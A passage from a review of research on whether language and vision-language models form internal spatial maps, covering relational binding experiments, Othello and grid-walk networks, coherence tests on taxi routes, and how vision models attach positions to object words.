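Qin and colleagues extended this work to chains of relations. They concluded that a model represents each person's role in the whole structure separately from the person's name, and that the two simply add up:

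$$h(n, s) \approx u_n + v_s$$

Here *h* is the hidden state for a name *n* in role *s*, and *u* and *v* are separate vectors for the name and the role. To test this, the researchers recorded the hidden states for "Daisy" when she came last in a family and when she came first. Subtracting one from the other should cancel the name and leave only the difference in role. They added this difference to the hidden states for "Alice" in another prompt and subtracted it from those for "Carol". In most settings, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had traded places.

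The researchers also checked whether a "role" was only a word's position in the text. They swapped the position signals for Alice and Beth in two ways, and the answers hardly changed. This rules out a simple count of words, but a role could still be something like "second person mentioned", with the first person linked to the second and the second to the third.

#### Implanting a false memory

The attention mechanism retrieves earlier information through pairs of vectors called keys and values. The key determines when later tokens retrieve the pair, and the value is the information they receive. In Gemma-3-27B, performance on family questions began to drop substantially only after Qin and colleagues had removed name information from all but about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 percent of the total.

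They then replaced the values that supplied Alice's name with values from a prompt about Daisy. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no single family tree fits both answers.

This doesn't prove that the model has no overall layout. An atlas's index could list Leeds at square C4 while the map has "York" printed on that square. The index and the label would disagree, but the distances on the map would be unaffected. The edit to Gemma similarly changed how the model got from a role to a name, which could happen whether the roles were points in a layout or nodes in a graph.

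The one-way error also depended on the type of question. When the researchers edited keys instead of values for yes-or-no questions about families, the model accepted both that Daisy was Beth's mother and that Beth was Daisy's daughter.

### How far does this carry over to space?

Three of the 14 settings are spatial. Their prompts place a library, a museum and a station from east to west, from north to south, or one ahead of another. In all three, Gemma-3-27B's answers after the swap were again mostly those expected from stored links.

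But the spatial version is a weaker test than the family version. Suppose the first prompt puts the library east of the museum and the museum east of the station, so the station is west of the library. The second prompt puts the library west of the museum and leaves the other relation unchanged. The museum is then east of both the library and the station, and either of those could be farther east. A model that stored locations should therefore answer "Unknown" after the swap. However, Qin and colleagues report that their models don't reliably give this answer when it is correct. A model with stored locations might instead guess, and happen to give the same answer as a model with stored links.

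The setting with exact ages avoids this problem because every answer is definite. If Alice is one year older than Beth and Beth is one year older than Carol, then Carol is two years younger than Alice. If Alice is instead one year younger than Beth, Carol and Alice are the same age. The age differences are equal steps along a line, much like coordinates. The results again favored links, so the best evidence about one-dimensional layouts comes from a task about age.

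Other findings carried over less well to the spatial settings. The additive split between names and roles failed in all three, and some edits to keys gave unexpected results for east–west and north–south. Qin and colleagues suspect that tokens after each name hold copies of the same information, which would conflict with the edited version. These copies might also explain why the spatial settings needed more keys and values than families did, about 1.7 to 4 percent of the total.

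The swap also can't detect every kind of layout. Suppose the model in the earlier example puts the cup at (0, 0) instead of the table. The book is then at (−1, 0) in both prompts, so copying its hidden states changes nothing, and the model appears to store only links. Adding a fourth object would help. If the text continues "The book is above the lamp", the researcher could change the relation between the cup and the book and copy only the hidden states from the sentence that introduces the lamp. The lamp's location would then be wrong even in a layout centered on the cup.

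Qin and colleagues did not test longer chains or scenes with two axes. Their results make it likely that models store simple spatial statements mainly as links between objects, but don't show that models store the layout of a furnished room the same way.

The study by Song and colleagues described earlier seems to point the other way. They found that a model's hidden states for a red circle could encode "left" even though no sentence related the circle to the square. But their descriptions listed objects from left to right or from right to left, which gives each object a place in the row without any chain of relations. Models may store whichever the text provides, whether positions or relations between objects.

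### Are distant pairs easier or harder?

How accuracy changes with distance gives another way to tell the two methods apart. Imagine several people ordered by height, where the text compares only neighbors in the order. If a model represents each person as a slightly blurred point on a line, people far apart in the order are easy to compare. If it follows links, each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. With a blur σ in each position and a success rate *p* for each link, the chance of a correct answer for two people *d* steps apart is roughly

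$$P_{\text{line}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{links}} = p^d$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. The table uses a blur of one step and a success rate of 90 percent per link, and counts any failed link as a wrong answer.

| Steps apart | Points on a line | Chain of links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 81% |
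| 4 | 99.8% | 66% |

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, looked for these opposite trends in 18 language models. Some questions used familiar orderings, such as countries by population, with no relations stated in the prompt. Others asked about unfamiliar people whose relative heights were given only in the prompt. In 15 of the 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar orderings and fell with distance for the new ones. Forty human participants showed the same contrast.

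The result agrees with that of Qin and colleagues and comes from a completely different method, although height is again a single dimension. The question is still open, since Russin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models did better on distant pairs even when the relations appeared only in the prompt.

Small networks show why familiar and new relations might differ. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), Geerts, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer networks to compare neighboring items in an ordered list of seven. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks also learned to compare items that were not neighbors. The main direction in their hidden states arranged pairs of items by how far apart they were in the order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026)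 similarly reports that the vectors for individual items collapsed onto a line in the correct order.

When Geerts and colleagues instead gave the network a new order in every prompt, it learned to find the matching pair and copy the answer. It could not infer the order of most pairs that were not neighbors. Training on such pairs fixed this, but accuracy still didn't rise with the distance between the items. A third network, first trained to fit linear equations to examples in its prompt, did arrange the items along a line. Transformers can therefore build a layout from a prompt, but matching and copying may be enough for the training task.

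This also fits the evidence on real places. The west-to-east order of cities is the same in every training text, so a network can gradually build it into its weights, whereas the positions of a cup and a book change from one text to the next.

### Problems with several steps

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* tests Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on longer spatial problems in English, Chinese and Arabic. The models had to answer each four-choice problem with a single letter and no written reasoning. The researchers wrote 2,000 training problems and 200 test problems for each task in each language. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in English. Guessing would give 25 percent accuracy.

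| Task | Example | Accuracy | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | B is to the left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C, and E is to the right of D. How is E positioned relative to A? | 49% | 0.37 |
| Heading | You face north, turn right, turn left, turn around and turn right. Which way do you face? | 28% | About 0 |
| Position | Start at (0, 0, 0), move forward by 3 units, then right by 2 units, and so on. Where do you end? | 62% | 0.40 |

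The highest R² for position was 0.46, from the same model in Chinese. The linear probes found no usable information about heading in any language, and the models' answers favored common directions such as north and east. Many errors on the position task were arithmetic, so some of the model's success there may come from skill with numbers.

R² peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply toward the end, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the spatial information is short-lived. A simpler explanation is that the model answers with a letter from randomly ordered options, so by the last layers it needs only that letter and no longer needs the coordinates used to choose it.

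#### Does changing the hidden states change the answer?

The researchers also ran the position task with one command changed, for example from "move left" to "move right", and patched activations from that run into the original one. The answers shifted toward the changed path, most strongly when they patched layers 14 to 18. This shows that the patched information matters, but the activations could have carried either the updated position or only the changed command.

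The researchers looked for shared features using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. They found that only 12 to 18 percent of spatial features overlapped between tasks, and concluded that the models have no unified representation of space. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each task, and features from separately trained autoencoders don't automatically correspond, so some of the apparent fragmentation may come from the method.

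Removing the most important features reportedly lowered accuracy by 29 percent on heading and 14.5 percent on position, while removing other features had almost no effect. The heading figure is doubtful evidence about space. Accuracy on that task never exceeded 28 percent, so it can't have fallen by 29 percentage points. A relative fall of 29 percent would take it from 28 to about 20 percent, which is below chance and suggests that the removed features affected how the model chose an answer letter.

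#### Weaknesses in the data

Llama scored between 0 and 4 percent on every task, while guessing letters at random would have scored 25 percent, probably because it began its answers with something other than a letter. Its scores are therefore almost useless as a measure of its spatial ability. Probes could predict relations from its hidden states about as well as from Qwen's.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent in places. The text gives a peak R² of about 0.25 for position in Qwen's English results, but the results table gives 0.40. For two models, the position results in Chinese and Arabic are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

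Another problem with the relations task is that its answers assume every step has the same length. In the example, E is directly behind A only if the step to the right is as long as the earlier step to the left. In ordinary English, "left" and "right" don't specify a distance, so a model that reads them as most people do can't be sure of the answer.

### One stated relation is enough to explain the scores

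Tehenan and colleagues identified single stated relations with an accuracy near 1.00, but for relations that take several steps, the R² was below 0.4. This could be because the hidden states store the stated relations but not the result of combining them.

Suppose a probe can recover only the last link, which is the sentence that introduces the object in question. In the relations task, each link is a step of length 1 in a random direction, and the correct answer is the sum of the steps between the two objects. Independent random steps have an average squared total length equal to the number of steps. The last step accounts for 1 unit of that, so

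$$R^2 = \frac{1}{\bar D}$$

where $\bar D$ is the average number of steps. The paper's instructions for generating problems make it possible to estimate this. Each problem has 3 to 10 links, each new object is next to an earlier one chosen at random, and the last object is never next to the first. If all allowed choices are equally likely, the two objects in the question are about 2.8 steps apart on average. A probe that read only the last link would then have an R² of about 0.36.

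The actual English scores were 0.37 for Qwen and 0.38 for Llama, and scores in the other two languages were lower. This calculation, which is not in the paper, means that the scores are not evidence that the models combined the links. It doesn't prove that the models failed to combine them, because an imprecise version of the correct total could produce the same R².

Scoring the probe separately by number of steps would help, because a probe that reads only the last link should have an R² of about 0.5 for two steps, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. Researchers could also subtract the last link from the correct answer and train the probe to predict the remainder. The probe should still predict well if the model has a single layout, but its R² should be near zero if the model has stored only the last link at that token.

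### Does a graph of links count as a spatial world model?

A graph of spatial relations meets Craik's standard for a world model, because its links correspond to relations in the scene and a model can use it to infer relations that no sentence states. It doesn't meet the narrower formal definition from Tehenan and colleagues, which requires a position for every object.

Whether a graph meets the condition proposed by Li and colleagues is less obvious. They require a simple function that turns hidden states into positions. In the example with the cup, table and book, adding two links gives the book's position, so a linear probe applied to both sentences could recover it whenever the sentences have the same structure. But if a text introduces objects in an unpredictable order, the links that must be added vary, and no fixed weighted sum can select them. A graph would therefore fail the condition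 in general, at least if "simple" means linear.

Most of what Qin and colleagues call a cognitive map seems closer to what some psychologists call a cognitive graph, which has local connections but no common framework. A cognitive graph is a real form of spatial memory, but a model that has one still has to compute the overall layout from it.

### Does written-out reasoning change this?

Models in both main studies had to answer immediately. Qin and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models could produce only one letter. Many models now write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and each word they write produces new hidden states that later words can draw on. Qin and colleagues point out that a model could reorganize its map while it reasons.

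A model might write "table (0, 0), cup (0, 1), book (−1, 1)" before answering. It would then have a single layout, even if it had stored only separate relations while reading the prompt. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* suggests that written reasoning stabilizes spatial representations in this way, but doesn't test this idea.

Models' written reasoning seems closer to following links than to building one overall layout. Russin and colleagues measured how many tokens of reasoning a model needed to come close to its best accuracy. In 18 of 19 models, new relations required more tokens than familiar ones, and the number grew with the distance between the two people. A model that first wrote out the complete order would need about the same number of tokens for any pair.

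Geerts and colleagues found that language models inferred more of the unstated relations when prompted to imagine the items along a line than when prompted to imagine them on a circle, where such inferences don't hold. The improvement was greatest when the stated relations conflicted with ordinary knowledge. This doesn't show that the models arranged the items along a line internally, because the instruction could also have made them follow the stated relations more carefully.

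A version of the swapping experiment could test this. The model would read the first prompt about the cup, table and book and write out its reasoning. The researcher would then replace the hidden states for the original second sentence with those for "The cup is to the left of the book", leave the written reasoning unchanged, and ask where the book is relative to the table. If the model still answered "above and to the left", it would be using the position it had worked out in writing, whereas "above and to the right" would mean it was using the stored links.

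## When does training on moves and routes produce a coherent map?

It is hard to find out why a large language model stores links in one case and positions in another, partly because outsiders rarely know exactly what its training text contained. Researchers avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on game moves, mazes or routes, where they choose the training data and know the true position at every step. They can train one network on aimless wandering and another on efficient trips through the same streets, then compare the results. Most of these networks have no more than 1.5 billion parameters, and each learns only one narrow task.

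### A board inferred from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. They didn't give it the rules or any information about the board, and they represented each square with an arbitrary token. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier done much the same with chess, and their network seemed to track the board, but they did not check whether its hidden states represented the board.

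After the Othello network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that left out every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02 percent. So the network can't simply have been recalling whole games.

Small neural network probes could read the board from the hidden states with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent per square, while linear probes never got below 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. A linear probe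 for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe gives each case a score of

$$s = w_1 m + w_2 t + b$$

The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*b*, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The probe therefore can't give both black cases a positive score and both white cases a negative one. A linear probe can miss a board that the network represents linearly if the probe uses slightly different labels.

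To test whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues changed one square at a time in the hidden states by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours". They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The two lists differed by 2.7 moves on average before the edit and by 0.10 after it. Li and colleagues got similar results with a more complicated edit, even for boards that no legal game can reach. These results are stronger evidence than steering Llama toward "left" or "above", because changing one disc affects which moves are legal elsewhere on the board, so promoting a single answer wouldn't be enough.

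Later work extended the finding to smaller and larger models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and report that all seven learned similar board features.

However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then there are few empty squares left and many of them are legal, so a simpler method may be enough to predict the moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board and a simpler method.

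### One board, many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the same network, argues that the network works out the board using many rules that each cover a few squares, rather than a single procedure. One rule fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is sometimes wrong, because the rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers correct the result. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the layers identified about 75 percent of them almost perfectly.

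Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested this reading by describing each neuron with a short list of conditions on the board. The descriptions worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer where such rules are most common. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered the probability of the move by 0.057 on average when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore partly implement the rules that describe them, but other mechanisms must also contribute.

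Readers of the 2024 report replied that an orderly algorithm would look much the same when examined from inside the network. A short program that checks for legal moves becomes a long series of local checks once it runs on a processor. If those checks all happened at once, as they do within a layer, they could easily be mistaken for unrelated rules. The network also can't update its board move by move, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. By the layer where the board after move 20 is complete, it is too late to use it to compute the board after move 21. Rough rules with later corrections may be close to the best this design allows.

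These replies seem right. The rules are also largely compatible with the claim that the network represents the board, since they describe how it computes and uses that representation, while the probes and edits are evidence that the representation exists. The rules matter more for how well the network generalizes. A rule about A4 to D4 doesn't apply to E5 to H5, so the network has to learn a separate version for each part of the board, and it may do badly where examples were rare.

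### Random walks and shortest paths

The Othello board is the same in every game, so a network can build its layout into its weights. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) prevented this by giving the places new names in every example. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and a million four-by-four grids, with a random two-letter name for each place. A typical sequence began "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", and the network had to infer the layout from the sequence alone.

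They trained three versions:

- The Foraging Model learned to predict each next step in random walks of 120 steps.
- SP-Hamiltonian read a walk that visited every place exactly once, then had to give the shortest path between two places.
- SP-Random Walk started as a copy of SP-Hamiltonian and received further training with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as its context.

The shortest-path task also requires spatial inference. The grid has 24 pairs of neighboring places, but a walk that visits all 16 places once directly connects only 15 of those pairs. If the walk goes three steps east, one south and three west, it takes seven steps to reach the place directly below its starting point, which is one step away on the grid. SP-Hamiltonian scored 100 percent on problems of the kind it was trained on, so it could find such shortcuts.

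It failed on almost everything else, scoring 0 percent on walks of any other length and 3.6 percent on paths straight across a five-by-five grid. SP-Random Walk did better, with 78 percent on those crossings and 42 percent on five-by-five grids overall. The Foraging Model got 98.3 percent of next steps right on five-by-five grids, but this test was easier. The model had to name only one legal direction and the place it led to, and 80 percent of randomly chosen directions on such a grid are legal.

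#### What the hidden states contain

A linear probe predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.15 from the Foraging Model's first layer and 0.93 from its eighth. The probe's two axes were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.04). In the last two layers, the model regrouped places by the moves they allow, merging the central places, where all four directions are open, into one cluster. SP-Hamiltonian, by contrast, represented places on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline almost identically, which may reflect a symmetry in its training walks.

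Baumgartner and colleagues also found how the Foraging Model takes a single step. They replaced the output of the first layer's attention at one direction word with the output from a different walk. If the original word was "EAST" and the replacement came from "NORTH", for example, the network usually named the place north of its current position. It followed the replacement direction in this way in 97.4 percent of trials, and in another 2.2 percent it named the place that came next in the other walk. So this layer mostly supplies a general instruction, such as to move one step north, which the network can apply anywhere.

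A further experiment tested how many layers each network needs before it can do without the direction words. The researchers set the hidden states of all earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer, then asked the Foraging Model to complete a loop, such as north, west, south and east back to the start. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they zeroed the states in the early layers and 100 percent from layer 8 onward. The shortest-path models' accuracy recovered only gradually in later layers, and they depended on the direction words throughout. The researchers conclude that the Foraging Model builds a self-sufficient map by layer 8, while the others keep retracing the path.

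The jump at layer 8 shows that the other tokens no longer depend on the direction words by then. It doesn't show that those tokens hold coordinates, since the network could already have computed that the loop ends at its starting point. The probe results make coordinates more plausible, but a more direct test would be to edit a place's coordinates and see whether the network's next step changes to match. The tests for the two kinds of network also differed, since completing a loop requires one place name and a shortest path usually requires several.

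#### A preference for turning back

After two or three steps, the Foraging Model always made a correct move and tended to backtrack, reversing the move it had just made. Its accuracy fell to 71 percent at about 11 steps, then rose above 96 percent after 30 steps, by which time the tendency to backtrack had almost disappeared. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a simple habit to a map.

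However, even an ideal map-builder would favor turning back at first. In a simple random walk, every legal move is equally likely, but a walker who hasn't yet found the edges of the grid can be sure only that the way back is open. The preference should fade as the edges become known, even if the walker's method stays the same. This doesn't explain the fall to 71 percent, since turning back is always legal, so the network seems to have trouble using a partly known map.

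#### What differs besides the walks

The comparison doesn't isolate random walks as the cause. The Foraging Model learned from every step of a 120-step walk, while the shortest-path models learned only from their answers, which averaged about four places. They received the walk as input but weren't trained to predict it. SP-Random Walk still depended on direction words in the same way, even after training with random walks as context. Predicting an exploratory walk may therefore matter more than receiving one as input, or further training may not have replaced a method that already worked.

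### Mazes

Networks that solve mazes can also encode the maze's layout in a readable form. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used a linear probe to reconstruct an entire maze from the hidden states of one token. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* reviews this line of work and describes attention heads that follow the connections between neighboring cells. It also describes evidence from interventions that the networks use their representation of the maze to solve it.

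These networks have more help than the Foraging Model. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), the prompt lists the maze's structure, and each cell has the same token in every maze, so the network can learn the grid once and reuse it. The mazes also contain no loops, so there is only one route between any two cells unless the solver doubles back. They therefore offer little chance to test whether a network recognizes a place it has reached by a different route.

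### Two tests of coherence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test for exactly this, using only a model's predictions. They treat the world as a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, which computer scientists call a deterministic finite automaton. On a street map, a state is the current intersection together with the destination. A classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, implies that any two truly different states differ in at least one possible continuation. This leads to two tests:

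- **Compression:** if two routes lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two routes lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are possible from one and reject them from the other.

In a four-by-four grid of two-way streets, "north, east" and "east, north" both lead from the southwest corner, (0, 0), to (1, 1). A model that accepts "east, east" after one of these routes but not the other fails the compression test.

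"North, east, east" leads to (2, 1). All four directions are open at both (1, 1) and (2, 1), so a test of the next turn can't separate them. But "east, east" is possible from (1, 1) and runs off the grid from (2, 1). Four three-step continuations, such as "north, east, east", also separate the two places. If a model correctly treats three of these five continuations as possible only from (1, 1), its recall is 3/5 = 0.6. If it also treats one other continuation as possible only from (1, 1) when it is possible from both, its precision is 3/4 = 0.75.

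A model with such failures can still score almost perfectly on next-step accuracy. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that always predicts "any column" encodes nothing about the board, yet its predictions are valid in more than 99 percent of states because columns are rarely full. Perfect next-step prediction after every possible sequence would guarantee a correct model of the world, but near-perfect prediction doesn't, because the errors can fall on the few steps that distinguish one state from another.

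### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks. The location column shows how often a linear probe identified the current intersection.

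| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks score very well on the usual measures. The shortest-path network found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips, but it usually treated two routes to the same intersection as if they had led to different places. The random-walk network made this mistake half the time, although its compression score was perfect when the test looked only one turn ahead.

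The compression test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the model rejects even one of 30 sampled continuations. Still, the failures probably come from particular pairs of routes that the network treats differently, because Vafa and colleagues found that the number of samples made little difference. If errors were spread evenly, an error rate of only 2.3 percent per continuation would fail half of all pairs, and doubling the number of samples would then cut the score from 0.5 to 0.25.

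The distinction test is less fair to the shortest-path networks. It requires a model to accept every legal route, including wasteful ones, but these networks were trained only on efficient routes. A network with a perfect map could therefore reject a legal route because it is wasteful. This would not explain a failure on the compression test, because the shortest way to the destination is the same however a driver reached the current corner.

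#### Impossible streets

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes imply. Their method kept every intersection in its true place and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map included streets that were labeled northwest but ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's mistakes. Still, the flyovers come from forcing all the routes into one map, and the network may not have a single map.

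#### Detours

The researchers replaced some of each network's chosen turns with other legal ones. With these detours at 1 percent of turns, the shortest-path network completed only about two-thirds of its routes, and at 10 percent it completed fewer than one in ten. The random-walk network still completed 97 percent of its routes with random detours at half of all turns, and 74 percent with detours at three-quarters.

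The network seems to have failed on nearly every route that had even one detour. The size of the training set implies an average route of about 38 turns. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, a route of that length has about a 68 percent chance (0.99³⁸) of having none. This calculation is not in the paper. A network with a coherent map could treat the rest of the journey as a new trip from wherever the detour left it, and this network was trained on millions of such trips.

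Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The original network scored 0.98 on compression, while one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0.00. Yet small neural network probes could read the board from the championship-trained network with about 90 percent accuracy, another case in which a probe recovers information that the network doesn't use consistently.

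Pretrained language models also did poorly on a version of the tests that used seating puzzles for three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, and the seven other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. Some of these failures may be noise, because a model that writes out its reasoning can answer the same question differently on different runs.

### Longer training and other objectives

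In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the Manhattan random walks again, with six passes through the data instead of one. A standard network scored 0.65 on compression, up from 0.50 in the original study, so some of the incoherence probably came from stopping training early.

They argue that standard training gives a network little reason to form a single summary of where it is. Attention lets the network look back at any earlier turn whenever it needs to, so it can predict well without combining those turns into a position. Their alternative, NextLat, adds a small network that must predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if this succeeds perfectly, along with next-token prediction, each hidden state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the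 future:

$$P(\text{future} \mid h_t) = P(\text{future} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state after *t* tokens, and the *x* terms are the tokens. The proof doesn't guarantee compression, because a hidden state that listed the whole route would also satisfy the equation, but NextLat did have the best compression score by a small margin. The last column is for random detours at three-quarters of turns.

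| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens (MTP) | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several future tokens (JTP) | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next hidden state (NextLat) | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

In these figures, coherence and robustness do not always rise together. JTP has half the compression score of ordinary training but handles detours slightly better, and MTP matches NextLat on detours without any gain in compression. A network can apparently recover from a detour without treating all routes to a place as equivalent.

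*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how a trained network extrapolates from a small amount of new data. Networks trained on Othello or on movement along a lattice tended to generalize based on which next moves were legal rather than on the full state. Similarly, places with the same available moves clustered together in the last layers of the Foraging Model. A network may therefore compute a full layout in its middle layers and keep only the legal moves by the end, which is all that predicting the next step requires.

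### What the training data must contain

The networks with the most coherent maps learned from data in which many different routes lead into and out of the same place. Random walks and random games have this property, but shortest paths mostly don't. Shortest paths also contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

The amount of data differs too. The random-walk network in Manhattan was trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-path network, and the random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to one. But the network trained on noisy shortest paths had a compression score no better than the shortest-path network's, even though it had about ten times as many routes and was as large as the random-walk network. This suggests that more data of the same kind isn't enough.

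Coherence also depends on whether earlier moves still help predict the next one once the current state is known. In a random game, the board and the player to move determine which moves can come next, so a network can ignore how the board arose without predicting any worse. In a championship game, the order of the moves may indicate which openings the players have studied, which could help predict the next move. A network that treated every route to a board as equivalent would then predict slightly worse, so an incoherent map may be the correct solution to the training task for such data.

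A direct test would keep the network and the number of training tokens fixed while making 1, 10 or 50 percent of the turns in shortest-path routes random. After each random turn, the route would follow the shortest path from there to the destination. If a few random turns were enough to raise the compression score, networks would mainly need examples of recovering from mistakes. If the score rose only when most turns were random, they would need something closer to full exploration.

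## How do vision-language models represent where objects are?

A vision-language model receives the layout of a scene in an image, whereas the networks trained on moves and routes had to infer the layout. But the model can still lose an object's position at any of several stages between the image and the answer.

### From pixels to tokens

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and updates these vectors through layers of attention. A projector converts the results into image tokens, which are vectors of the size the language model uses. The language model then processes these tokens, followed by the tokens of the question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, a 336-by-336-pixel image becomes a 12-by-12 grid of image tokens.

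The pixels in a patch don't show where in the image the patch came from, so the encoder has to add that information. Gemma 3's encoder adds a learned vector for each location before its first layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder instead makes attention between two patches depend on how many rows and columns apart they are.

The language model receives the grid as one long sequence, row by row. If rows and columns are numbered from 0, the token at row *r* and column *c* is number

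$$n = 12r + c$$

Token 47 is at the right end of row 3, and token 48 is at the left end of row 4, on the opposite side of the image. The token directly below token 47 is token 59. A token's place in the sequence still determines its row and column, which can be found by dividing by 12, but the network has to learn something equivalent to that division.

Alam, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, argue that this flattening and the choice of encoder both contribute to spatial errors. Many models use an encoder like CLIP, which could often match images with captions during training without recording where anything was. The researchers tried other encoders and two-dimensional position information in LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Both affected its spatial performance, but neither fully solved the problem. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language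 Models* (2026) reports that preserving rows and columns where the image tokens enter the language model improved results on several spatial benchmarks, though not all.

### Positions attached to words

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the language model copies an object's position from the image tokens to the word for that object. In "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the hidden state at "dog" would encode where the dog is in the image. The paper calls this part of the hidden state a spatial ID.

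To follow the position through the network, they used photographs and their mirror images. The question stays the same, but the correct answer changes. At one layer at a time, they replaced some hidden states from the original run with those from the mirrored run and measured how far the answer moved:

$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{swapped}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

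Each *P* is the probability of the answer that was correct for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the model answered as it did for the mirrored photograph. Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, and swapping all the text tokens did in later ones. Swapping only the object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, as expected if those words carry the position at that stage.

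As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the colors in the image instead of mirroring it. The shifts were erratic, ranging from about −20 to 20. The researchers took this as a sign that the mirror test isolates spatial information, but the control provides little evidence either way. Recoloring a dog hardly changes the probability that it is on the left, so the denominator is close to zero and even a tiny effect produces a large shift.

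#### Extracting a spatial ID

To extract the IDs, the researchers placed images of objects at each of 16 locations in a four-by-four grid, on top of random backgrounds. They asked a question such as "Is there a cup?" and recorded the hidden state at the object's name. Subtracting the average over all 16 locations removes what those hidden states share, including the object's identity. Averaging the remainders over *N* objects gives one spatial ID for each location:

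$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[h_o(i,j) - \bar h_o\right]$$

They did this for 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The 16 IDs form an approximate grid in the middle layers when plotted on a horizontal and a vertical axis.

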